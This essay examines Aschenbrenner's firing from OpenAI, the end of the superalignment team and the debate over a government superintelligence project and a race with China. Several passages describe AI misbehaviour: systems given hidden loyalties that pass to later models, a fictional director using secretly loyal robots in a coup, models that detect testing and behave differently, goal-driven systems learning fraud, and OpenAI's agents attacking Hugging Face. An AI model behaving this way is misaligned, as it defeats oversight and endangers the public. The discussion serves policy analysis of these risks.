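Aschenbrenner complained about OpenAI's security internally before he did so publicly, and he says the internal complaint contributed to his firing. OpenAI denies this. He gave his account in the interview with Patel, and OpenAI has responded mainly in short statements to reporters. Much of the other information comes from two news reports. In April 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* broke the news, citing one unnamed person. In July, The New York Times revealed a breach at OpenAI in an article that The Star also published as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

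| Date | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker enters OpenAI's internal messaging systems | The Star |
| April 2023 | Executives tell the staff, but not the public | The Star |
| 2023, month uncertain | Aschenbrenner sends a memo on security to board members and gets a formal warning | Aschenbrenner |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces the superalignment team | OpenAI |
| About September 2023 | He shows a planning document to three outside researchers | Aschenbrenner |
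| November 2023 | The board dismisses chief executive Sam Altman, who returns within days | OpenAI |
| April 2024 | OpenAI fires Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov | The Information |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resign, and the team dissolves | Both men, and press reports |

### The security memo and the 2023 breach

The memo was about OpenAI's security, which Aschenbrenner told Patel he had thought "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. He says he first showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom found it helpful. After what he calls a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. He says the board apparently pressed the company's leaders about security, and within days those leaders let him know they were very unhappy with him. The human resources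 department gave him an official warning. He says one of its staff told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called that response totally absurd. A memo proposing extra checks on Chinese employees could reasonably have alarmed the department, since federal and California law forbids OpenAI from excluding people based on nationality. But Aschenbrenner describes the memo only as a warning about theft, which makes the reported reaction hard to defend. He concedes he probably wasn't at his most diplomatic.

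Patel suggested in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone around his managers. But Patel also thought it odd to treat the board as an adversary, because its job was to make sure the company followed its mission. Directors cannot do that if they hear about security only from the executives responsible for it.

According to the Times, the hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The executives also told the board, according to a reprint of the article in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. They kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government.

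The breach supports Aschenbrenner's view that a laboratory can lose valuable methods even if its model weights stay safe, because people explain those methods to one another in writing. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual, but that is only partly reassuring, since a private individual could still sell what he found to a government.

But the dates are hard to reconcile. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", the date when an employee's first shares become theirs to keep. Companies usually set this a year after someone joins. If OpenAI did so, he joined no earlier than April 2023, around the time the staff heard about the breach, and could hardly have written a memo there some weeks before the breach. The Times nevertheless identifies this breach as the incident he alluded to on the podcast. He may have misremembered the order of events or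 meant another incident, or OpenAI may have used a different cliff. A footnote to Patel's transcript says only that an earlier link there pointed to the wrong incident.

### The document he shared

OpenAI told employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. He says that when he and others pressed the company for details, it named a document he had written about the preparations, safety work and security that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He says he first removed a mention of a future computing cluster. The document still linked to internal slides, but outsiders could not open them.

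When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–28 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He thought this was harmless because OpenAI had publicly said that its superalignment team would try to solve its problem within four years, by mid-2027. But a deadline for a research problem doesn't commit a company to a date for AGI, and OpenAI had not publicized a lack of timelines for preparedness. An executive could have found the line embarrassing, and perhaps confidential, even though it would have been of little use to a competitor.

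Aschenbrenner's stronger defence is that staff at the time often shared safety ideas with outside researchers. If so, OpenAI punished him for something it let others do. He says a few dozen former colleagues have since told him the decision was "insane", but he doesn't name them.

His own security proposals make his defence a little awkward. The rules he wants in *Lock Down the Labs* would not let an employee decide for himself that an internal planning document was safe to share outside the company. He could fairly answer that the rules should protect weights and training methods, and that outside criticism of safety plans does more good than harm.

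By his account, OpenAI had other complaints. It said he had been unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document. He says he had spent one day on it more than six months earlier and had shared it from his work account without trying to hide anything. OpenAI also objected that he had told outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project, and it cited a private message he had sent a colleague on the subject.

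### Was the memo a reason for the firing?

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI explicitly told him that it was firing him instead of giving him a warning because of the security memo. When Patel asked about this, he clarified that the company meant the warning he had already received for the memo. On this account, OpenAI disciplined him over the document but chose dismissal because of the memo, so an employee with a clean record might have kept his job after doing the same thing.

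OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company was grateful to Aschenbrenner for raising his concerns, but that this "did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

OpenAI accepts that he raised concerns, and the Times reports independently that he sent the board a memo. He accepts that he shared the document, but his account is the only source for the claim that it was the alleged leak. OpenAI did not identify the leak in its statements to the press, and The Information could not establish what either of the fired researchers had leaked. He and OpenAI contradict each other on whether the memo counted against him. The written record of his warning and dismissal, if there is one, would probably settle that.

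Office politics may also explain the firing. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's attempt to remove Altman. During that crisis, most employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Aschenbrenner thought the board should resign because it had lost the staff's trust, but he refused to sign the letter, partly because it did not call for an independent board. He says he was one of a handful who refused, despite pressure to sign.

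A company lawyer later asked him what he had done during those events, whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he thought about AGI, security and government involvement. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also reported these questions, which have little to do with whether he had sent out a confidential file. The dismissals were among the first staff changes to become public after Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

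Two facts are evidence against a purge. Aschenbrenner recalls that Leike did not sign the letter either, yet Leike stayed until he chose to leave. OpenAI also fired Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team, over an alleged leak at the same time. Aschenbrenner's story about the memo does not explain that firing.

His account deserves some weight because it is detailed and includes things that don't flatter him, such as the forgotten recipients and his lack of tact. OpenAI had also promoted him a few months before the firing, with warm praise from Sutskever. But he told the story on the day he published essays about the laboratories' poor security, and a story of being fired for the same complaint helped his case. Most likely, the shared document broke the company's rules, or could pass for a breach, and his managers treated it severely because they were already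 tired of him. He partly accepts this, as he told Patel it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to say that he and the company had come to disagree and should part.

### The end of the superalignment team

Five weeks after the news of Aschenbrenner's firing, the team he had worked for no longer existed. Sutskever announced in mid-May that he was leaving after almost a decade, and Leike resigned immediately afterwards. Fortune (2024) grouped their departures with those of Aschenbrenner and two others who had worked on safety, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. But Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point.

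OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its existing computing power when it announced the four-year effort. Aschenbrenner says the company used this promise to recruit people and then decided not to keep it. He thought reasonable people could disagree about the right amount, but he objected that OpenAI had made a public commitment because new products would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research, and had then let products take priority anyway.

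The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023, and the total was growing quickly. If the company's capacity roughly tripled each year, as Aschenbrenner assumed for the largest training runs, that fifth would be about 2 per cent of the total by the middle of 2025. OpenAI could therefore have kept the promise with a shrinking share of its computing power, which makes a failure to do so harder to excuse. In April 2026 the newsletter Tech Brew discussed the pledge under the heading "Safety on paper only" in its summary of a New Yorker profile of Altman.

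By August 2024, only about 16 of some 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained at OpenAI, according to a count by Kokotajlo published in Fortune (2024). He did not think they had coordinated, and described people "individually giving up". Altman gave his own explanation two years later, telling The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

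These departures make it more believable that OpenAI had little patience for a critic on the safety team. They support the details of Aschenbrenner's case less strongly, since Leike and Kokotajlo left voluntarily.

### Agreements not to criticise the company

In the same weeks, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising it, and that its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of people who refused. For many staff, those shares made up most of what they had earned there. Kokotajlo said he had given up his shares to avoid being bound by the agreement, according to Fortune (2024). Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he had not known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed".

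Aschenbrenner pointed out that he had no vested shares to lose, because he had not reached his vesting cliff. OpenAI offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he would sign, and he refused, telling Patel that "freedom is priceless". This offer was closer to an ordinary severance payment, which companies often make in return for silence, and he said that such a case might be different from taking away vested shares. If he had accepted, he quite possibly could not have given the interview.

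Such agreements also distort the evidence about OpenAI, because former employees who signed them could not safely confirm or correct the accounts of critics who had turned the money down. Later in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms if they criticized it. In July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

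Aschenbrenner's interview came out on the same day that a group of current and former OpenAI employees published a statement asking for better whistleblower protection. Transformer reported that many of them feared retaliation. The previous week, two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had argued in The Economist that nobody could trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

### The dismissals of 2026

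On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three more people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the organisation it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. He says a manager told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

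Aschenbrenner had made almost the same defence two years earlier. In both cases OpenAI accused safety staff of giving outsiders information they should not have had, denied that it was punishing criticism, and kept the details private. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances".

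Korbak was speaking to METR as part of his job, whereas Aschenbrenner relied on what he took to be an informal custom of talking to outsiders. OpenAI also says that its investigation of the three found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described. Its statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), claims that the company has never dismissed an employee for raising concerns, which would cover Aschenbrenner too. Outsiders could test that claim if they knew how often other OpenAI staff had shared similar material with outside researchers, and what had happened to them.

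## Should a government project build superintelligence?

One of OpenAI's complaints about Aschenbrenner was that he had told outsiders AGI would become a government project. He argued this publicly in *The Project*, the fourth chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and defended it against Patel in the interview. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and the trillion-dollar cluster would be built at record speed.

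### Forecast or recommendation?

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a forecast. He expects a few frightening demonstrations, such as an AI helping a novice make a bioweapon, to alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027. The leading labs would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars, and democratic allies would join.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to respond to AI as it did to Covid, late and clumsily. In the spring of 2020, he was buying masks and betting against the stock market while officials still played down the virus. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of more than 10 per cent of GDP. The government took longer to commit to the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, it formed a committee and gave Fermi $6,000 for research, but the full effort began only in December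 1941.

But Aschenbrenner also argues that the country needs the project. He calls it the only sane option, and says that if the government will step in anyway, it should do so a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, to allow time to improve security and merge the laboratories. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. These are recommendations, so The New Atlantis is fair in saying that he both calls for a new Manhattan Project and expects one.

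Aschenbrenner accepts that his forecast of a government project could be right and the project could still be a disaster. Forecasting a project can also help bring it about. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits his essays with bringing the idea into the mainstream, and later in 2024 a commission that advises Congress formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project is not inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion, two companies could split the market and both make a profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and a government can be heavily involved by signing contracts with several companies.

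Aschenbrenner could accept most of this, because he allows for anything from a defence contract to nationalisation. That range makes his forecast more likely to come true but less informative. Some government involvement was always likely, and most of the dispute is about the much bolder prediction of a single merged laboratory.

### The case for The Project

Aschenbrenner starts from the claim that superintelligence is more like nuclear weapons than the internet. He thinks that it would make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that the first task would be to defend against engineered viruses, superhuman hacking and drones that could destroy the nuclear deterrent. Civilian uses would come later, as they did with nuclear energy.

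Patel offered a different comparison, saying that if 100 million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann appeared tomorrow, nobody would propose nationalising them, though he would worry if one power got them all. Aschenbrenner replied that people do worry about the rise of China, and that this would be like a hundred times that within a few years. Patel's worry about one power matters more than either comparison, because whoever controls the chips controls every copy of an AI system, while a real von Neumann can quit or move abroad.

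Aschenbrenner also argues that private companies could not protect superintelligence from a state that made stealing it a top priority. He considers this nearly enough to justify the project by itself. When Patel asked whether he would still want a national project if China were not close behind, he said yes, because Russia, Iran or North Korea could use stolen systems to make biological weapons even if their clusters were much smaller. He conceded that if AGI had arrived in 2005, when the United States had no serious rival, the government could have been less involved.

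However, the need for protection doesn't show that the government should run the research. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations and follow federal security rules. Officials could vet staff and guard data centres at several AI companies in the same way. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the rules for weapons are stricter. In a footnote he points out that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. His preferred version of The Project would keep companies as partners, which would give them an unusually large role in building a weapon of mass destruction.

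Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should command a weapon like superintelligence. He says that letting a start-up build it would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expects clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars to leave only two or three leading developers, and he thinks a company with a six-month lead might be able to overthrow the government. OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, but this safeguard had already failed when the board tried to remove Altman.

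Finally, Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions because they have already controlled weapons that could kill the whole population. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who preferred long-established institutions to newly designed ones. In the interview he also praises the *Landfrieden*, the laws that banned private feuds in the Holy Roman Empire and sent disputes to court.

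The nuclear record supports Aschenbrenner less than he suggests. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's approval, but carrying out the order depends on people who might hesitate. In 1974, during Richard Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out an unusual order from the president. Nuclear weapons are also of little use to someone who wants to govern the country he is threatening, whereas superintelligence could run a police state.

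### The forms and the checks

Aschenbrenner says The Project need not put researchers on the military payroll. He thinks it would most likely be a joint venture, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In the interview he also compares it to Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the American government ordered Covid vaccines from private companies before anyone knew whether they would work.

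The US government may already have the legal means to centralise AGI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) says that the Defense Production Act lets a president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential supplies. By claiming the necessary computing power, the government could in effect ban large training runs outside its own project without nationalising any company. The paper adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. When Patel asked policy specialists in Washington about nationalisation, they told him it was very difficult, but when he asked about superintelligence, they guessed that nationalisation would happen. Aschenbrenner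 called that the short summary of his view.

He names several checks on the project:

- Congress would have to vote for the money. He notes that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and neither did the vice-president, and he does not want to repeat that.
- Courts and the First Amendment would continue to limit what the government could do.
- Close allies would share control. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent.
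- Developers would train the AI systems to follow the constitution, as officers must refuse unlawful orders.

Countries outside this alliance would have to give up their own superintelligence programmes to get the share of the benefits he would offer them.

Britain's experience suggests that allies are a weak check. In 1946 Congress passed a law that largely ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. The United States no longer needed British help. Similarly, Congress's control of spending is a check only while the project needs money from Congress. A project that could earn trillions of dollars, or build its own factories with robots, might not need that money for long.

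### What Patel disputed

Patel said that Americans want to beat China to prevent a top-down authoritarian system from winning, so he saw little point in putting the most important technology under a top-down government. He wanted private companies to meet government security standards and then sell AGI widely, so that McDonald's, JP Morgan and some unknown start-up would all become more productive. He argued that society already relies on private owners of dangerous things without depending on their kindness. A modern fertiliser manufacturer, for example, could have blown up ancient Rome. Aschenbrenner answered that a company with superintelligence, unlike a fertiliser company, might be able to overthrow the United States government.

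Patel replied that a president could use the same power for the same purpose. He expected Donald Trump to be president in 2025 and asked why Trump would be a safer owner than Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Patel conceded that he would worry about private control if either man's company were a year ahead in superintelligence, but he would worry just as much about Trump in that position. If progress were slower, he would prefer the companies. Aschenbrenner replied that the American constitution has a better record than OpenAI's board. He is right, but American institutions built that record while presidents still needed the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants.

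Patel also thought the record owed more to luck than it seemed to. He said American institutions had nearly broken several times and that dictatorship is the default state of mankind. He compared Aschenbrenner's confidence to the belief that nuclear war must be unlikely because there has been none for 80 years. When he added that armed citizens make a takeover harder, as the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan suggest, Aschenbrenner said the government could use nuclear weapons on the whole country. Patel conceded this too easily. A government can't rule a population by destroying it. It needs human soldiers to occupy the streets, unless it has an army of robots.

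Patel and Aschenbrenner came closest to agreement on timing. Patel said nationalisation is nearly impossible to reverse, so the country should wait until it knows how fast AI is improving. Aschenbrenner said he did not expect the government to act before the situation was clear, and that it would probably act too late. He valued the companies' existing safety policies partly because they would give warning, and said an automated AI researcher would be the signal for urgent action. Patel accepted this, and said he would follow a market-based approach until someone like Alec Radford could be automated.

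Good security takes years to build, so a government that waited for an automated researcher before doing anything would probably have lost the model weights already. It could avoid much of this risk by helping the companies with security early and deciding later whether to take control of them. Vetting and guarding are intrusive, but they are easier to undo than a merger.

Aschenbrenner had no good answer to Patel's question about what would happen after a government project built superintelligence. He expected civilian uses to follow, just as Boeing had used its experience building bombers to make the 707 airliner. Patel pointed out that Boeing needed customers. He asked, if the project already had robot factories, fusion reactors and decades of new science, "What are they trading with us for?" Aschenbrenner said he did not know how economic distribution would work and that it would be rough,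 but he still saw no alternative.

Aschenbrenner said earlier that companies such as Meta could spread the benefits by releasing models about two years behind the best ones. But by his own Gulf War comparison, a public two years behind the government project could be as badly outmatched as Iraq was. A private monopoly would create the same problem, while several companies competing for customers would have more reason to sell their best systems.

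Patel and Aschenbrenner also disagreed about whether a government project would work well. Patel doubted that merging three laboratories with different code and research methods would speed anything up. Aschenbrenner cited Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind, which he called "a little messy", but Patel pointed out that those teams already belonged to the same company. Patel also said that Warp Speed was the only part of the government's Covid response that worked, and that private companies led it. Aschenbrenner agreed that companies would lead The Project too. He admitted that private investors might be able to pay for the trillion-dollar cluster, though he thought it would be hard. In the essay he says he isn't confident that a government project would handle safety decisions competently.

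By this point Aschenbrenner was defending a partnership led by companies, and Patel had accepted that government involvement in security made sense. Patel still wanted several developers, with officials approving large training runs. He worried that racing to protect the free world might end with an "American AI Leviathan". As a comparison, he said that Britain went to war for Poland in 1939 and won, but the Soviet Union then occupied half of Europe.

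### Who would the AI systems obey?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) addresses both men's fears by covering heads of state as well as company executives. Like Aschenbrenner's argument, it starts from the fact that even dictators depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. It describes three ways advanced AI could remove that restraint. A leader could replace staff with systems that openly obey only him. A developer could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which they would pass on to the next generation when they helped build it. Or a few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. People attempting a coup would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

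A single project makes the last two dangers worse. No competitor would have systems good enough to resist the project, and few outsiders would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty. Forethought illustrates this with Project Prometheus, a fictional American programme set in 2030. Its director replaces his researchers with AI systems, makes all later systems secretly loyal to him, and eventually orders military robots to surround the White House.

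The story is fiction, but it relies on an assumption Aschenbrenner shares. He says in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. Likewise, once a government project had replaced its few hundred researchers with AI, hardly anyone inside would be left to refuse an order or warn Congress.

Aschenbrenner proposes training the systems to obey the constitution. Forethought also recommends that AI systems follow the law, but explains why this is hard. Suppose an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, without saying which comes first. In a crisis, the president might claim that an order is legal and Congress that it is not, before any court has ruled. A robot may not know enough to judge, and a president with good AI advisers could prepare a persuasive legal argument. Generals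 may also refuse to buy weapons that can disobey them.

Human officers face the same uncertainty, but thousands of them decide separately, and some will refuse. Copies of one model would probably all reach the same decision, so one flaw in its training could decide the outcome. For similar reasons, Forethought wants armed forces to use AI from several independent developers, and wants nobody to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. The government could follow this advice much more easily if The Project were a set of contracts with competing companies than if it were one merged laboratory.

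### Racing or stopping

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) object more to anyone building superintelligence soon than to who would own it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects such systems to escape human control by default. They name seven ways an American national project could fail: losing its lead, letting dangerous abilities spread, provoking a war, running into technical limits, losing control of its systems, failing to gain a decisive advantage, or letting someone abuse the power it created. They think any of these would stop the project from reaching its goals, and most would be catastrophic.

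They also rate the danger under four policies:

| Policy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

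These ratings are their own judgements, but the ratings partly support Aschenbrenner. Barnett and Scher rate private development as likely as a government project to end in loss of control of AI, and more likely to let terrorists misuse it. They doubt that private development can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI becomes strategically important. They largely share Aschenbrenner's forecast but reject his recommendation. If the government starts a project, they want it to look for evidence that its strategy is too dangerous and, if it finds any, switch to enforcing a halt. They point out that a halt would be easier to arrange with fewer developers.

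Aschenbrenner also wants to be able to delay. He thinks a single project could spend three or six months of its lead on safety, while competing companies would feel pressure to continue. But Barnett and Scher warn that the safety problems may take years or decades to solve. Six months would be enough only if he is right that the problems are manageable. The pause also depends on America staying well ahead of China, and other countries might respond to a national project by racing harder.

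Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes ways to make a central project more cautious. She thinks its main advantage is that one set of stopping rules could apply without a less careful American company gaining from them. Any technical worker could halt a training run, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Before training a new model or letting staff use it, a team would have to show an expert board that the risk was acceptable. Congress would give the board binding authority, and the board would vote before training began and before access was widened, among other points. Nobody can yet show that the risk is acceptable for systems much more advanced than today's, so she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

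She also wants a formal way for staff to dissent, with a representative to speak for anyone who wishes to remain anonymous. Such a procedure is meant for complaints like Aschenbrenner's about security at OpenAI. Her measures would work best against haste and wishful thinking, and less well against a leader who wants power, because he could ignore the board or replace its members. In its 2024 paper, Forethought asks what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had become enormously powerful, and says it has not seen a convincing answer.

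### One developer or several?

Forethought guesses that centralising development in a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It expects a single project to be more closely tied to the president and to share less of its technology, since no competitor would force it to sell. Better security might not make up for this. A single project would have more money to defend fewer systems, but it would attract more determined attacks, and officials might be able to protect several companies well enough.

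Forethought disagrees with Barnett and Scher partly because they estimate the danger from AI itself differently. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI systems pursuing their own goals at under 10 per cent, so it gives more weight to the risk of tyranny. Someone who considers loss of control the most likely outcome would reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a better chance of stopping.

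Having several developers is safer only if they can restrain one another. If each of three chief executives had a 2 per cent chance of attempting a coup, and any attempt would succeed, the total risk would be about 6 per cent, three times the risk from one executive. But if the other two companies could expose or block an attempt, the risk could be much lower than 2 per cent. Patel's argument depends on the companies being able to do this, and Aschenbrenner assumes that they could not.

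Which of them is right depends largely on the speed of progress. At the old pace of a tenfold gain in effective compute each year, a six-month lead meant having about three times as much effective compute. A rival that far behind can still understand what the leader is doing. If an intelligence explosion produced five orders of magnitude of gains in a year, the same lead would mean having about 300 times as much, and the number of companies might matter very little. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI gradually becomes a de facto world government.

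One of Forethought's proposals would keep several developers close together even then by requiring the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. The rivals would be about a year behind at the old pace of progress, and about ten weeks behind in the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner imagines. The sales would also put powerful weights in more places, so the government would have to guard every buyer as carefully as the leader.

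This arrangement answers Patel's objections better than one merged laboratory would, and still gives the government the security role Aschenbrenner wants. But officials would have to enforce the rule within weeks against the most powerful company in the country, while that company's systems were improving faster than the government's. Congress would therefore need to pass the rule well before anyone had an automated AI researcher. Like the security work, it can't wait for the signal Patel and Aschenbrenner agreed on.

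## Is it a sound plan to get ahead of China and then offer it a deal?

Aschenbrenner wants an eventual agreement with China, but he thinks the United States has to be well ahead before it offers one. He told Patel that America and its allies should first lock down their secrets and build the 100 GW cluster on American soil. Once both governments could see that the democracies were going to win, Washington would offer what he calls an "Atoms for Peace arrangement", after President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Washington would promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and not to use it against China. China would accept a cap on its computing power relative to America's, and the two countries would stop racing to build new weapons of mass destruction.

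### Breakout

Patel asked why the United States should not start with cooperation instead. Aschenbrenner said that would be ideal, but he expected an agreement between equals to collapse because of breakout, where one party breaks the agreement and suddenly races ahead. Cutting nuclear arsenals from 60,000 warheads to 10,000 is stable, he argued, because a country that secretly built another 10,000 would still face destruction if it attacked. He said a ban on all nuclear weapons is unstable because the first country to build a bomb would have the only one. He also cited the 1930s, when most of Europe had disarmed and Germany gained a large advantage by quickly building an air force.

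He thinks a pause on AGI would resemble the total ban. Two countries that stopped just short of AGI would each know the other could start an intelligence explosion at any time. "If we can get three months ahead, we win," he said, speaking for either side. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he adds that governments have struggled to keep climate treaties, which ought to be much easier.

Aschenbrenner's historical examples are less clear than he makes them sound. The United States and Russia made most of their warhead cuts after the Cold War ended, when neither expected the other to attack, so the stability of the smaller arsenals may not have been the main reason for the cuts. Germany announced its air force in 1935, although the Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have one, and Britain and France chose not to stop it.

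An agreement can survive easy cheating if the other side has time to notice and respond. American negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran wanted Iran to need at least a year after a breach, instead of two or three months, to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Patel had argued about warning time with Richard Rhodes, who thought six months would be enough for other countries to agree on an invasion. Patel doubted this for nuclear weapons, which a country can hide in submarines and mountains. He thought an AI agreement might be easier to enforce, because satellites can see a giant data centre and a cruise missile can destroy it.

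Aschenbrenner agreed that data centres were vulnerable and saw this as a danger. But it would also help to enforce an agreement, since a country that cheated could lose its cluster before it gained anything. His argument is strongest against a pause "on the cusp of AGI", when three months might be decisive. If the two countries stopped much earlier, a cheater would first have to train several more generations of better models, and each of the largest training runs now takes three months or more.

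### What the lead would buy

Aschenbrenner most fears a race in which the two countries are a few months apart. Neither would dare to slow down, and new weapons might upset deterrence every few weeks. He would like the United States to have the kind of lead it had during the Second World War, when the German bomb project was years behind. With that much of a lead, it could spend six months making its systems safe.

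Aschenbrenner says the plan works only if the laboratories protect their secrets, and he does not expect them to. "We're probably going to live in the bad world," he told Patel. The gap between the countries also looks small. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1. If the United States used those six months to work on safety, it would have no lead left to negotiate with.

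So the plan is partly a reason to improve security now. It gives much less guidance to an American government that reaches AGI a few months ahead of China, which Aschenbrenner considers more likely.

### Can a few months make superintelligence safe?

Aschenbrenner calls controlling superintelligence a hard but solvable technical problem. He worries little about the first stage of training, because a model that only predicts text isn't scheming. He worries more about training systems to pursue goals over long periods. A system that learns by trial and error to make money may learn to commit fraud, and further training will then reinforce it. Developers can train the system not to lie or break the law, but only while people can still tell when it does.

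Aschenbrenner expects the first automated researchers to be manageable, partly because they would probably reason in English that people could read. A year of explosive progress might replace them with systems of an unfamiliar design, whose reasoning nobody can read. A failure at the start of that year would be bad, and by the end it could be catastrophic. His main hope is to have the automated researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. A country with a clear lead could hold back for three months and give this research 90 per cent of its computing power.

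He also expected scientists to get better at measuring alignment, which would make any danger obvious. That has not happened yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. A reassuring test result may therefore be poor evidence of how a system will act outside the laboratory. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he worried about the ambiguous cases, where he thought a safety margin mattered most.

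Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied to the series within days. He agreed that superintelligence was probably near, that the labs were careless and that their security was far too weak. But he disagreed with Aschenbrenner about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. He thought the field had only untested ideas for doing so, and that a superintelligence built with them would most likely kill everyone, whichever country built it. He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.

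The physicist Max Tegmark made a related argument in *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay criticizing the strategy of winning as a coalition of democracies. He called the competition a suicide race because neither country knows how to control what it is trying to build. He thought each government had a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building AGI they could not control, and to encourage them to build more limited AI tools for science and industry.

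Another objection is that even if alignment is solvable, the speed Aschenbrenner's plan requires could make it harder to solve. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) grants the hawks' assumption that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage. It argues that the advantage is most likely to be decisive if AI improves extremely fast, because rivals could copy gradual progress or interfere with it before the leader got far ahead. Control methods would then have to work on systems far beyond those that researchers tested them on. Aschenbrenner therefore needs an intelligence explosion fast enough to beat China but slow enough for safety research to keep up. This may be possible, since his automated researchers would speed up safety work too, but safety research is harder to speed up if nobody can measure whether it has succeeded.

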